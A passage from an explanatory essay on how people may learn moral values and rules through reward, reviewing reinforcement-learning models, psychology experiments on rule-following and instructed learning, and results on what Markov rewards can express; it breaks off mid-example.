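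In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached its own goal, which required the learner to move a boulder out of the way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report that the learner internalised this helpful behaviour too, although it gained nothing from helping except the caregiver's reward.

In these simulations, reaching the green square has become an end for the purposes of choice, because it has a positive reward of its own. The simulations also suggest what may protect some values from later updates, a question Sotala left open. The internal model learns only while the caregiver is watching, so it does not change when she is away and no reward comes.

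The researchers built this protection into the model, though, so the simulations show that it would work, not that children have it. Oddly, the formula also implies that the learner would give up going to the green square if the caregiver stayed but stopped caring. P would still be 1 and the caregiver's reward would be 0, and the learner's internal model would learn from the new zeros. By this logic, a boy would keep sharing his toys when his father is away but stop when his father is in the room and takes no notice. Developmental psychologists could test this. If children keep sharing in both cases, they must have some further way of protecting their values.

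### Extinction

According to Rigoli, animals gradually stop working for a cue that keeps coming without any innate reward, a process called extinction. This makes the cue in Parkinson's experiment look more like an outdated estimate than a lasting end. If a cue's value starts at 9 and falls by a fifth with each unrewarded presentation, it is below 1 after ten presentations. If the cue had become an end, the animal should keep working for it more than for a cue that never predicted anything. Experimenters would need to continue such tests for much longer than three half-hour sessions to find out.

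Rigoli could reply that ends can be unlearned too. People can want something for its own sake without wanting it forever, as when they lose interest in hobbies they once loved. But if a learned end fades whenever reward stops, it differs from a means mainly in how quickly it fades. That would suit the middle level of his hierarchy, where values depend on the situation, but it would not support the top level, where a person is supposed to follow a rule long after it has stopped bringing reward.

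However, extinction does not seem to erase what an animal has learned. Rigoli describes evidence from classical conditioning that an extinguished response can return when the animal meets the cue in a different place, such as another experimental chamber, or after some time in the same place. The animal seems to keep what it first learned while also learning that the cue no longer predicts reward in that place or at that time. Rigoli thinks learned ends may behave the same way, but nobody has tested this systematically.

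If they do, a woman who stops being generous because her colleagues never notice may become generous again when she changes jobs, since she would have given up generosity only at that office. Allport's banker is an easier case, since he left the sea before anything could extinguish his liking for it.

People's ethical values seem to last much longer than an animal's interest in a cue. Rigoli cites a large body of research to support his view that people settle these values mostly when young. He takes this as a hint that learned ends become harder to gain or lose with age.

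But values may last because they still lead to reward. Few people go through a long run of good deeds that nobody appreciates. If one generous act in four brings thanks worth 10, then under the Rescorla-Wagner rule the value of generosity stays at about 2.5 on average, which may be enough to outweigh what the person gives up. People also choose friends and jobs that suit their values, and these continue to reward them. And if temperament helped to form a value, it may also help to maintain it.

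Emigration comes closest to a natural test. When a man moves from a village where everyone respected his piety to a city where nobody notices it, he loses most of the approval that may have taught him to be pious. If he still prays every day after twenty years, piety may have become an end for him. But he may still get approval from other emigrants he prays with on Fridays, or expect a reward from God, so researchers would have to find out why he prays before counting him as evidence for either side.

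## How abstract rules are learned

The emigrant who prays every day must have formed the idea of piety, which also covers fasting and caring for graves. Nobody can perceive piety itself the way an animal sees a light or hears a tone. So even if predictors of reward become ends, we still need to explain how a person gets from particular acts to a rule that covers them. People might generalise from acts that brought rewards, or build long routines out of short ones. They might also work out rules from how others apply them, or learn from how their own moral choices turn out.

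### Generalising from rewarded habits

Rigoli imagines a person who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents, and who now values each of these for its own sake. At some point the person's brain infers what the three have in common, "respecting tradition", and the person then pursues tradition in new situations too. Research on conditioned reinforcement has so far dealt only with concrete things such as lights and sounds, so Rigoli's idea remains speculative.

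Ordinary reward learning might partly explain how people learn abstract rules. In the full Rescorla-Wagner rule, all the cues present on a trial share one prediction error, which is why blocking occurs. Suppose a person has three habits that each bring approval worth 10, and each habit has one feature of its own and the shared feature of being traditional. Each time the person practises a habit, the shared feature gains as much value as that habit's own feature. After all three have been learned, the shared feature is therefore worth 7.5 and each habit's own feature 2.5. A fourth traditional practice, such as a harvest festival, would then be worth 7.5 to the person before anyone had praised them for it. It would be worth 5 after only one rewarded habit and 9 after nine.

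This works only if the person already notices that the habits are traditional. The habits also all please the parents. If the person notices both features, each feature gets a value of about 4.3, so a traditional festival that the parents don't care about is worth only about 4.3. An onlooker could not tell which feature mattered more until a habit had only one of them, for example if the parents left their church.

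*Value signals guide abstraction during learning* (Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reward affects which features people build a rule on. The 33 participants had to learn which of two fruits each cartoon character preferred. The characters looked like Pac-Man and differed in colour, mouth direction and stripe angle. In each block of trials, two of these features determined the preferred fruit. Participants knew that one feature was irrelevant, but not which one. They could learn all eight combinations of features separately, or find the two features that mattered and learn only four combinations.

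The researchers fitted a four-combination and an eight-combination reinforcement learning model to every block. The four-combination model fitted better in 212 of 449 blocks, mostly those that people solved quickly. Most people started with the eight-combination strategy, but by the last block most were using the four-combination one.

A second experiment tested whether reward could cause the change. In a brain scanner, 22 of the same people earned money by making a disc on a screen grow. They did not know that the disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one of the features, such as a colour. They later played the fruit game again. The four-combination model fitted better in 123 of 176 blocks (70 per cent) when the rewarded feature was relevant to the rule, and in 90 of 176 (51 per cent) when it was irrelevant.

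This is good evidence that reward can guide abstraction, but the abstraction is modest. Participants only had to ignore one of three features, and they knew they should. The experiment also did not test whether anyone came to value the rule for its own sake.

Balcarras and Womelsdorf (2016), in *A Flexible Mechanism of Rule Selection Enables Rapid Feature-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave their participants no such hint. People chose between coloured shapes to earn gold stars, and in some blocks only the colour or only the shape predicted a star. For 22 of the 32 people who learned the task, the best-fitting model was one that keeps a value for every colour and every shape, adds up the values of each type, and ignores one type once the other is far enough ahead. Simple stored values can therefore be enough to select a rule such as "go by colour". But the participants already had the categories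 of colour and shape, and only had to learn which to use. A child must first acquire the category of tradition, perhaps from language.

### Routines and subgoals

Computer scientists developed hierarchical reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning becomes too slow to be practical when there are many situations and actions to try, not to explain how people acquire high-level values. *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations* (Botvinick, Niv and Barto, 2009) suggested that the brain might solve the problem in the same way.

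The main idea is the option, a routine that a learner can choose as if it were a single action. For example, "add sugar" is an option made up of grasping a spoon, scooping up sugar, moving the spoon over the cup and tipping it. Each option has a set of situations in which it can start, a policy for what to do at each step, and a condition for stopping. Options can contain other options, so "add sugar" can be part of making coffee or making tea. In another example, a learner needs seven correct choices in a row to reach a goal, but only two if it has one option for the first four steps and another for the last three. With two alternatives at each choice, this reduces the number of possible sequences from 128 to 4.

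To learn the steps of an option, the learner needs some sign of success before the final reward arrives. Hierarchical reinforcement learning therefore adds a pseudo-reward for reaching a subgoal, such as having cream in the coffee. The pseudo-reward helps the learner improve the option, but it does not count when the learner decides whether the option is worth doing.

In *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011) looked for signs of pseudo-reward in the brain. Participants played a video game in which a truck collects a package and takes it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new place. If the package starts three steps from the truck and five from the house, then jumps to a point five steps from the truck and three from the house, the whole trip still takes eight steps. If delivery is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the trip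 is worth 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.3 before and after the jump, so the ordinary prediction error is 0.

But the subgoal is now farther away. If collecting the package has a pseudo-reward of 10, its value falls from 10 × 0.9³ = 7.3 to 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9, an error of −1.4. In nine people, jumps like this changed the brain's electrical activity in much the same way as bad news about a reward does. In brain scans of 30 other people, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, increased with the size of the setback. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* cites another study, by Diuk and colleagues, that found error signals for both goals and subgoals.

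Players might have enjoyed collecting packages, in which case ordinary prediction errors would explain the results. To test this, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues had 22 more people choose between two packages. Anyone who wanted a package for its own sake should have favoured the nearer one, to get the pleasure sooner. The players chose the package with the shorter total trip, and the distance to the package made no appreciable difference. Their brains probably registered progress towards the package, as other players' brains had, but these players wanted the package only as a means to the delivery.

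That makes hierarchical reinforcement learning a poor explanation of ultimate values. Its higher levels are longer activities that include the lower ones as steps, as making coffee includes adding sugar. Generosity is more general than sharing a biscuit, but it isn't a longer activity that includes sharing as a step. An option also has a stopping condition, such as finishing a PhD, but "do not lie" has none. And a learner should stop choosing a routine that no longer leads to reward, whereas people are supposed to follow an ultimate value even then. Rigoli classes hierarchical reinforcement learning as a theory of planning and does not use it to explain how ends are learned.

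Reward-based learning may do better at explaining which means people single out. Botvinick and colleagues ask how a learner discovers options that will be useful for many future problems. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* calls this a major challenge and describes one promising answer, which is to record the situations that recur on the way to final goals. A doorway is one example. Being trusted could be another, since people often need trust before they can make a friend, get a job or borrow money. A girl might learn to seek trust without hearing a word for it, though she would still want it as a means to other things.

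### Working out a rule from how others apply it

The philosopher Shaun Nichols gives a larger role to statistical reasoning in *Rational rules* (2021). *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (Kusev, Martin and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view that children learn new moral rules by observing what other people do and the consequences. They then revise their beliefs about how widely a rule applies as they see people apply it. A child could learn this way without being rewarded or punished herself.

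One principle such a learner could use is the size principle. If two rules both fit the examples, the rule that covers fewer cases gains support with every example. In symbols:

P(examples | rule) = (1 / size)ⁿ

Here size is the number of cases that would break the rule, and n is the number of examples seen. The formula assumes that each example is a random draw from those cases.

Suppose a girl in a park sees adults scold people over litter. The rule might be "do not drop litter", which people can break in four ways. Or it might be "do not leave litter lying", which they can break in those four ways and in eight others that involve walking past litter someone else dropped. These numbers are invented. Each scolding for dropping litter has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the broad one, so it triples the odds of the narrow rule over the broad one.

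| Scoldings seen, all for dropping litter | Odds of narrow rule to broad rule | Probability of narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

If the broad rule were correct, it would be a strange coincidence that all three scoldings were for dropping litter. Even if the girl had started by thinking the broad rule four times as likely, she should now give the narrow one a probability of 87 per cent. But a single scolding for walking past litter would disprove the narrow rule. This kind of inference might help explain why people often judge doing harm more severely than letting it happen, if most of the examples children see are of things people did.

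These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the examples are drawn at random. Adults may be less likely to scold people who walk past litter simply because they don't notice them. If each of the eight extra cases is a tenth as likely to lead to a scolding as the other cases, each example favours the narrow rule by a factor of only 1.2. After three examples, the narrow rule's probability is then 63 per cent instead of 96.

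The principle can lead to broad rules even though it favours narrow ones. A girl who hears adults praise people for sharing food, lending tools and visiting the sick cannot explain all three with a rule about food. "Be generous" may be the narrowest rule that covers them. By the same reasoning, the person in Rigoli's example should prefer "respect tradition" to "do whatever people approve of", because the second rule covers many more acts than the three that won approval.

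A person can know a rule without valuing it. The girl in the park may remember what adults forbid only to avoid a scolding. For her to value the rule, something must also make her want to follow it, such as a wish for approval or admiration for the people who keep it. Rigoli's calculation takes the rules as given, so it doesn't explain how people learn them. The two accounts could fit together if people learn possible rules from others' conduct and then come to value some over others based on expected reward.

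### Learning from the results of moral choices

Kusev and colleagues tested whether adults would learn a moral rule that was new to them. In an online task, 130 people imagined that kidnappers had taken two groups of hostages and would let them save one. Pictures showed each group as the face of a die, with small figures of people inside the dots. Both groups had the same number of people, but in one group they were crowded into fewer dots. Some participants saw "correct" when they saved the group with fewer dots, and others saw it when they saved the group with more. The rest received no feedback.

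After 30 rounds of this, everyone made 20 more choices without feedback. People kept following the rule they had learned. Those taught to choose fewer dots did so 94 per cent of the time during training and 97 per cent afterwards. People who never received feedback also developed a preference, though a milder one, for more dots, which they chose 67 per cent of the time.

In a second experiment, with 240 new participants, one group in the final rounds really was larger. The table shows how often people saved the larger group when it had fewer dots.

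| Training | Saved the larger group |
|---|---|
| Taught to choose fewer dots | 96% |
| No feedback | 89% |
| Taught to choose more dots | 66% |

People did move away from the learned rule when following it would mean more deaths, as Kusev and colleagues emphasise, but the last row also suggests that an arbitrary rule learned a few minutes earlier led people to save the smaller group about a third of the time. In that condition, the more consistently people had followed the rule in training, the less likely they were to save the larger group (r = −0.63).

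The participants probably didn't think the rule was right. They may have taken "correct" to mean only that the computer accepted their answer, and nobody gave them a reason to care about dots. The experiments show that people can learn a rule from feedback and will apply it to new cases, but they can do this without valuing the rule.

*Learning From Outcomes Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules versus Cost-Benefit Reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2026) reports four experiments in which a total of 2,328 people responded to realistic dilemmas. In each dilemma, a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs against benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the consequences of their decision before the next dilemma. Over 13 choices, they came to rely more on whichever strategy had led to better results. An earlier version, *Learning from Consequences Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules vs.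 Cost-Benefit Reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and colleagues, 2023), reports that the change carried over to participants' answers on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire about general moral views.

These results fit a theory in which reinforcement learning applies to ways of deciding as well as to single acts. As an invented example, suppose a woman values following rules and weighing consequences at 5 each. She follows a rule three times, and each time the result is bad enough to count as 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of following rules falls from 5 to 4, 3.2 and then 2.56. A common formula turns such values into a probability of choice:

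P(weigh consequences) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(5 − 2.56)))

Here β measures how strongly differences in value affect her choices. If β is 0.5, she now weighs consequences 77 per cent of the time, up from 50.

According to UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), a summary of a talk by Lieder, people relied more on the strategy that had produced morally better consequences "in their view". This is the most direct evidence that learning from outcomes can change how people use abstract rules. To learn this way, people must already be able to tell a good outcome from a bad one, so they must have had some values before the experiment, such as concern for the people affected. Lieder also argues that attention affects what people learn, so someone who never looks at how a choice affected distant strangers will learn little from the harm it did them.

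If a few bad results make someone rely less on a rule, the rule looks more like a means than an end. A woman who values honesty for its own sake may think a lie was wrong even though it turned out well. Some people may still have such values, since the experiments measured changes across many people, some of whom may not have changed at all.

This learning could be model-based, or people could store a value for each strategy in the model-free way. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, by Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, adapts a laboratory task that can separate the two. In such tasks, each first choice usually leads to one situation but occasionally to another. If a choice leads to its less usual situation and the result is good, a model-free learner will tend to repeat the choice, while a model-based learner will tend to switch to the other choice, because that one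 leads to the good situation more often. If people do store a value for each strategy, a strategy could keep its appeal for a while after it had stopped working, as the pellet cue did for Burke's rats.

### Values in the way people divide up possibilities

People have to divide the world into choices before they can learn which choice is best. Reinforcement learning theorists call this division the state space. According to one philosophical argument, a person's values lie partly in how they make this division.

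A woman who grew up keeping Jewish dietary law, which separates meat from dairy, might become an atheist and sincerely reject the law, but still ask herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch. If she asked "spicy or mild?" instead, she might eat something different. Her old values still affect her choices, although neither meat nor dairy has any special value for her now.

A reward theorist could reply that the best way to divide the world depends on what a person finds rewarding, so the division only reflects their rewards. The worth of a division can be written as:

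worth of a division = worth of the best plan it allows − cost of using it

For example, a man who cares about birds is buying windows. Birds are less likely to fly into glass with a visible coating. Suppose that sorting the windows by coating leads to a plan worth 9 and takes effort equivalent to 2, for a net value of 7. Sorting them into single and double glazing leads to a plan worth 5 and takes effort equivalent to 1, for a net value of 4. If people always divided their options in the best way for their current rewards, he would sort by coating, and knowing how he sorts would add nothing to what we could learn about his values from his rewards.

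People don't always do this. Some divisions come from the past, as the woman's does, and others from language. French speakers tend to use a new verb when somebody changes direction, while German speakers often describe the whole movement with one verb. In a 2018 study, Gerwien and von Stutterheim asked people to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it at a change of direction. Redrawing every division whenever one's values changed would also take a lot of effort, so it may be sensible to leave most of them alone.

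This shows that current rewards do not determine how a person divides up possibilities, but it is less clear that the division is itself a value. The case for calling it a value is stronger with the man buying windows. Caring about something includes paying attention to it, so if he never thinks about birds when he makes decisions that affect them, we might reasonably doubt how much he cares. The woman's question at lunch, though, could be just a habit. If she felt no reluctance about eating a cheeseburger, it would seem odd to say she still valued the law.

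The argument suggests another way people could acquire values. Someone who spends years with a brother who loves birds may start to notice birds just because the two of them plan things together, and he might then come to care about birds. Cortese's scanner experiment showed that reward can also change what people notice, so influence can run in both directions.

### What rewards for single acts cannot express

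In standard reinforcement learning, the reward function is Markov, meaning the reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened before. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are sets of acceptable behaviour that no such function can capture.

This example has the same structure as one of theirs. A father has time to read to one child each evening. Over Monday and Tuesday, he wants to read once to Anna and once to Ben, in either order. Let a and b be the rewards for reading to Anna and to Ben on Monday, and c and d the corresponding rewards on Tuesday.

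| Plan | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, then Ben | a + d | Yes |
| Ben, then Anna | b + c | Yes |
| Anna both evenings | a + c | No |
| Ben both evenings | b + d | No |

The totals for the two fair plans add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unfair plans. The fair plans therefore cannot both be better than the unfair ones, whatever numbers we choose. If both fair plans are the best available, the unfair plans must be just as good as the fair ones.

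*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards (2024)* gives the general condition for a Markov reward to make a set of behaviours, and no others, the best ones. The set must amount to a list of permitted actions for each situation, from which the person can pick freely. "Do not lie" fits, because each lie breaks the rule whatever the person did before. Taking turns does not fit, nor does "always go in the same direction", an example that both papers use. Abel and colleagues tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable behaviour in small simulated worlds and found that, in nearly all cases, a Markov reward could not express some of the sets.

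The father's difficulty disappears if Tuesday's situation includes who heard Monday's story, because a reward for reading to the other child is then enough. Abel and colleagues left rewards that depend on history out of their analysis, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. Over 30 evenings, there are more than a billion. But the father only needs to know which evening it is and how many stories Anna has had so far, a number from 0 to 30. Fairness is then easy to express as a reward, provided he has already worked out what to count.

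He could also keep two separate scores, one for each child, and require each score to reach at least 1. Only the two fair plans pass this test. Hamidi and Deacon note a proof that rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more than a single number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward (2023)* examines what such rewards add, starting from the same kind of two-choice problem.

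Another of Abel's examples concerns situations that never arise. Suppose two men behave identically all their lives, but one would have betrayed his friend if anyone had offered him money. No Markov reward can rank the loyal man's way of acting above the other's, because both men collect the same rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis (2022)* responds to such cases by defining preferences over outcomes, which makes the two men equally good. That is a consistent position, but many people care about a friend's character as well as his actions.

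Hamidi and Deacon also discuss the conditions preferences must meet for a Markov reward to represent them. One is completeness, which requires that for any two outcomes, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone who cannot say whether justice matters more than mercy, and does not think they matter equally, does not meet this condition. No single reward function can represent all her preferences, though she may still have learned to value both through reward.

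## Which level controls behaviour when they conflict

A person who has learned a rule and cares about it will still face situations in which breaking it would be more rewarding. Rigoli expects the person to follow the rule unless a strong cue, such as the palace in Alexander's case, tempts them to break it. Nobody has tested this claim directly. The nearest evidence comes from studies that used imaginary dilemmas, false hints and small sums of money.

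### Pushing a man off a bridge

In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. A bystander on a footbridge can stop it by pushing a large man onto the tracks, which will kill him. In another version, the bystander drops the man onto the tracks by flipping a switch that opens a trapdoor. The outcome is the same, but people are much less likely to approve of pushing.

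Cushman (2013) explains such judgements by distinguishing between valuing actions and valuing outcomes, which he links to model-free and model-based learning respectively. Pushing people has usually turned out badly, so a model-free learner stores a low value for it, whatever it would achieve today. Psychologists have often explained these judgements as a contest between emotion and reason, but Cushman objects that each side involves both. Someone who wants to save five people must care about them as well as count them, and someone who recoils from pushing must first have worked out what kind of act it is.

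*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) adds a third system, called Pavlovian, which is an inborn tendency to approach whatever predicts reward and to hold back when something bad seems likely. In Crockett's account, the brain adds up the values the three systems give to an action and turns the total into a probability of choosing it. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. Doing nothing is worth 0, and the choice formula is the same as before (β = 0.5).

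| Source of the value | Push the man | Open the trapdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based: five lives saved, one lost | +4 | +4 |
| Model-free: how such acts turned out before | −4 | 0 |
| Pavlovian: recoil from the expected screams and injury | −2 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | +3 |
| Chance of approving | 27% | 82% |

None of the three is an abstract rule. Someone who followed "do not kill" would refuse in both versions, and someone who followed "save as many lives as possible" would act in both. A person who opens the trapdoor but will not push is following neither rule consistently, though they may well quote the first one if asked why they refused.

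People also think opening the trapdoor is worse than diverting the trolley onto a side track where the man happens to be standing. Crockett explains this by how people think through consequences, though a rule against using a person as a means could also explain it. People tend to cut short any line of thought that reaches something awful. On the side track, the man's death and the rescue are separate consequences, so a person can neglect the death and still count the rescue. With the trapdoor, the rescue comes about through the death, so neglecting one means neglecting the other. Suppose each life is worth 1 and this habit halves the weight of whatever it affects. Diverting the trolley is then worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and opening the trapdoor is worth only (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.

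Some evidence suggests that people value actions in themselves, apart from their outcomes. Cushman and colleagues had people perform pretend violence, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar nonviolent movements. If they had been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have been about as bad. A moral rule is also hard to invoke as the explanation, since none forbids hitting a doll. In related studies, people who said they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when the two sets of questions were asked two years apart. How upset they said they would be to see a footballer break his leg predicted these judgements weakly or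 not at all.

Stress and mental distraction also make people more likely to reject the sacrifice. Both should interfere with working out consequences, so this fits the idea that refusing takes little thought, but applying a rule known since childhood also takes little thought. Hardly anyone could have learned the value of pushing a person off a bridge by doing it. Crockett suggests that people may learn the value of such acts by watching others or imagining the results. This is plausible, but it makes the stored value hard to measure independently of the judgement it is supposed to explain.

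### False hints about where the reward is

People's refusals in the dilemmas can look like rule-following when they may have a simpler cause. Experiments on instructions instead test whether people can keep following what they have been told when what they learn from reward contradicts it.

In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning* (2009), Doll, Jacobs and colleagues had people choose between symbols that were correct with different probabilities, and falsely told them that a particular symbol was the best or the worst. People kept choosing in line with the instruction even though their own results contradicted it.

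Decker, Lourenco and colleagues (2015), in *Experiential reward learning outweighs instruction prior to adulthood*, turned the task into a game about a hungry mouse. The 87 players, aged 6 to 34, saw pairs of coloured mouseholes and had to find the cheese. In two of the three pairs, one hole had cheese 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. Players saw an on-screen hint that one of the 30 per cent holes had a good chance of containing cheese. Each player saw each pair 60 times, and players of all ages gradually learned to prefer the better hole to the recommended one.

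The players then chose between the recommended hole and the other 30 per cent hole, without feedback. Adults picked the recommended one 81 per cent of the time, children 61 per cent and adolescents 54 per cent. Only the adults' choices clearly differed from chance.

Doll and Decker explain the adults' preference by a bias in learning. For the recommended option, the prediction-error rule becomes:

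V(t+1) = V(t) + a × b × (positive error) + a × (negative error) / b

Here a is the learning rate, and b sets how much the hint distorts learning. If b is 1, the hint has no effect. If b is 2, good surprises count double and disappointments count half. The learned value of a recommended hole that has cheese 30 per cent of the time settles where gains and losses balance, at 0.3b² / (0.3b² + 0.7). With b at 2, that is 0.63 instead of 0.30. A player with that bias would still prefer the 0.70 hole to the recommended one, but would rate the recommended hole about twice as high as an unrecommended hole with the same chance of cheese.

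The typical adult's estimated bias was larger, at 3.31. Under the same formula, the recommended hole's value would settle at 0.82, above that of the 0.70 hole, but adults gradually moved to the 0.70 hole. The formula therefore can't fully explain their choices during learning.

Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, offer a different explanation. They ran a similar task and analysed data from 103 people, who also favoured a falsely praised symbol over an equally good one, by odds of nearly five to one. The model that fitted best added a fixed bonus to the praised symbol's value at the moment of choice, without changing how people learned. If the symbol's learned value is 0.30 and the bonus is 0.25, the person treats it as worth 0.55, even though they have learned its value accurately.

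If instructions distort learning, the higher level controls behaviour by changing the lower one, and after a while the two no longer conflict. If instructions add a bonus instead, the levels still conflict and the higher one prevails each time. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by telling participants, before the final choices, that the hint was false. The hint's effect should disappear at once if it was a bonus, but persist if it had distorted what they learned.

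Both explanations could be partly right. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* reports that instructions changed learning signals about unpleasant outcomes in those two regions but not in the amygdala. If so, at least one part of the brain learns from outcomes regardless of what a person has been told.

These players were acting in their own interest as they saw it. They wanted the cheese, and the hint was information about where to find it. The experiments show that beliefs from instruction can persist when rewards contradict them, which would help a rule survive if people follow it because they think it benefits them. But these results are not evidence that people will follow a rule they know is against their interest.

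### Waiting at a red light

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports an online task in which following a rule costs participants money. Each participant moves a circle to a red traffic light and then across a finishing line. They start with a dollar and lose five cents every second. The instructions explain that they will earn most by moving as fast as possible, but also state that "the rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green". The light takes 12 seconds to change. Nobody punishes those who cross early, nobody else gains or loses from their choice, and the researchers cannot identify participants.

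Most people obeyed the rule to wait, including 58 per cent of those who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost and 70 per cent of those who did not. By following the rule, people gave up 48 per cent of what they could have earned. In a version with a grey area and a cross instead of traffic lights, 60 per cent still obeyed, so familiarity with traffic lights does not explain the result. Chance is also a very unlikely explanation, because the four sets of experiments had 14,034 participants in all.

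Repeating the task did not teach people to stop obeying the rule. One group of 239 people did it alone three times, after answering the questions about cost, and obedience went from 50 per cent to 63 and then 59. The 13-point rise means that at least 13 in every 100 people broke the rule the first time, earned more money, and then obeyed the second time. A learner who cared only about the money would have kept breaking the rule.

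Social expectations explain part of the obedience. Almost 80 per cent of a separate group of observers thought other people would find waiting very appropriate. The group's median guess was that 60 per cent would wait, which was close to the actual share. The researchers then asked new participants what they would do under different assumptions about other people.

| What the participant was told to assume | Obeyed if 0–20% of others did so | Obeyed if 81–100% of others did so |
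|---|---|---|
| Share of others who disapprove of breaking the rule | 35% | 56% |
| Share of others who follow the rule | 29% | 56% |

Seeing real rule-breakers had a similar effect. On the second attempt, 77 per cent of people obeyed when they were alone, compared with 55 per cent when they watched six others jump the light. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) also found in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* that examples of rule-breaking lead people to break rules more.

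About 23 per cent of people said they would obey the rule regardless of what others did or thought. Gächter and colleagues treat this as the minimum share of people who respect rules for their own sake. In a later replication, 55 per cent obeyed and about 27 per cent would have done so unconditionally, so expectations about other participants could account for roughly half of the obedience.

The unconditional half is hard to interpret because the scenarios varied what other participants thought, but the experimenter always wrote the rule. Someone who wanted the experimenter's approval would have obeyed in every scenario. Gächter and colleagues accept that their rule creates pressure to comply, but reply that this is what rules do. They also repeated the experiment with students in a laboratory, where 60 per cent obeyed, but the experimenter knew who those students were, so a wish for approval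 could also explain that result. People prone to shame were more likely to obey, which fits Byrnes's proposal that people react to how they imagine they look to others.

People may also have obeyed out of habit. Most adults have followed thousands of instructions and have usually been better off for it, so obeying may have a high stored value. Habit would explain why fewer people waited after the questions made them think about the money, but it would not explain as well why some people who had already profited from breaking the rule went back to obeying it.

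When the researchers added reasons to obey, the effects were fairly modest. Obedience rose from 55 to 61 per cent when breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. A 10 per cent chance of losing all one's earnings made almost no difference, but a 90 per cent chance raised obedience to 78 per cent.

These results support only part of Rigoli's claim. People do follow a rule when doing so brings no reward, but they had learned this rule only minutes earlier and had not chosen it for the rewards it might bring. Rigoli could say that their ultimate value was "follow the rules", which has been rewarded in many other settings. But many people stopped following the rule once they saw others do so, so even that value does not govern everyone who holds it in every context. Waiting also cost only about fifty cents, and the same people might not follow a rule if it meant giving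 up a career.

Rigoli explains rigid rules by the effort they save the person who follows them. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) propose instead that such rules help people deal with ambiguity about why somebody failed to cooperate. For example, a man who breaks a promise may have had a good reason or may be making one up. If the rule allows no exceptions, his neighbours don't need to find out which. On this view, a community can benefit from a rigid rule even when it saves the person following it no effort.

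### Rules that people refuse to sell

If people follow some rules without weighing up rewards, their brain activity might differ when they do so. Gregory Berns and colleagues looked for this difference in 2012 by offering people real money to sign statements that contradicted their own values. They treated a value as sacred if a person refused to sell it. Brain scans showed more activity for sacred values in the left temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain, and in part of the prefrontal cortex. Earlier studies had linked these regions to retrieving rules. They concluded that people look up sacred values as rules about right and wrong rather than calculating costs and benefits.

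In *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025) draw a different conclusion from a wider review of research. They agree that people refuse to trade moral values for money, but they report that moral values largely involve the same brain areas as other values, above all the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which respond to food, money and praise. In one study they describe, silent prayer activated the reward circuit in devout Danish Christians, but only in those who prayed regularly. In another, Mormons' ventral striatum became active one to three seconds before the peak of what they called feeling the Spirit.

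The two sets of findings are less opposed than they seem. A woman might retrieve the rule "never betray a friend" and then find the thought of breaking it repellent, and a scan could show either step, depending on what the researchers compared. Berns compared values that people would sell with values they would not. The religious studies measured experiences that believers enjoy, and enjoying prayer differs from holding a principle. Neither kind of study can settle the question from the location of brain activity alone, because each of these regions has several functions. Decety and colleagues, for instance, describe the right temporoparietal junction as important for working out other people's intentions.

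Decety and colleagues also say that people with strong moral convictions tend to avoid information that might correct them. This suggests that a rule can also control behaviour in a cruder way. If a person never looks at the bad effects of following it, the lower levels can't learn from them.

### Money for oneself and pain for someone else

Levels can conflict only if the brain keeps the competing considerations separate. If it merged them into one number as it learned, the person would have a single preference and nothing to resolve. Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023) tested whether the brain separates or merges them in *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*.

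Their participants chose repeatedly between two symbols. One symbol brought them more money 80 per cent of the time and equally often gave another person a painful electric shock. The other usually brought less money and a painless shock. After each choice, they saw a video of the other person's face. Of the 79 people who took part online, 29 mostly spared the other person, 24 mostly took the money, and 26 showed no clear preference.

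After ten choices, the researchers sometimes announced that there would be no more money, or no more shocks. They then looked at the next choice, before anyone could learn from the change. This works like a devaluation test, with one of two outcomes removed.

Suppose money and the other person's comfort each range from −1 to 1, and a considerate woman gives money a weight of 0.3 and comfort a weight of 0.7. Once she has learned the odds, she expects the following.

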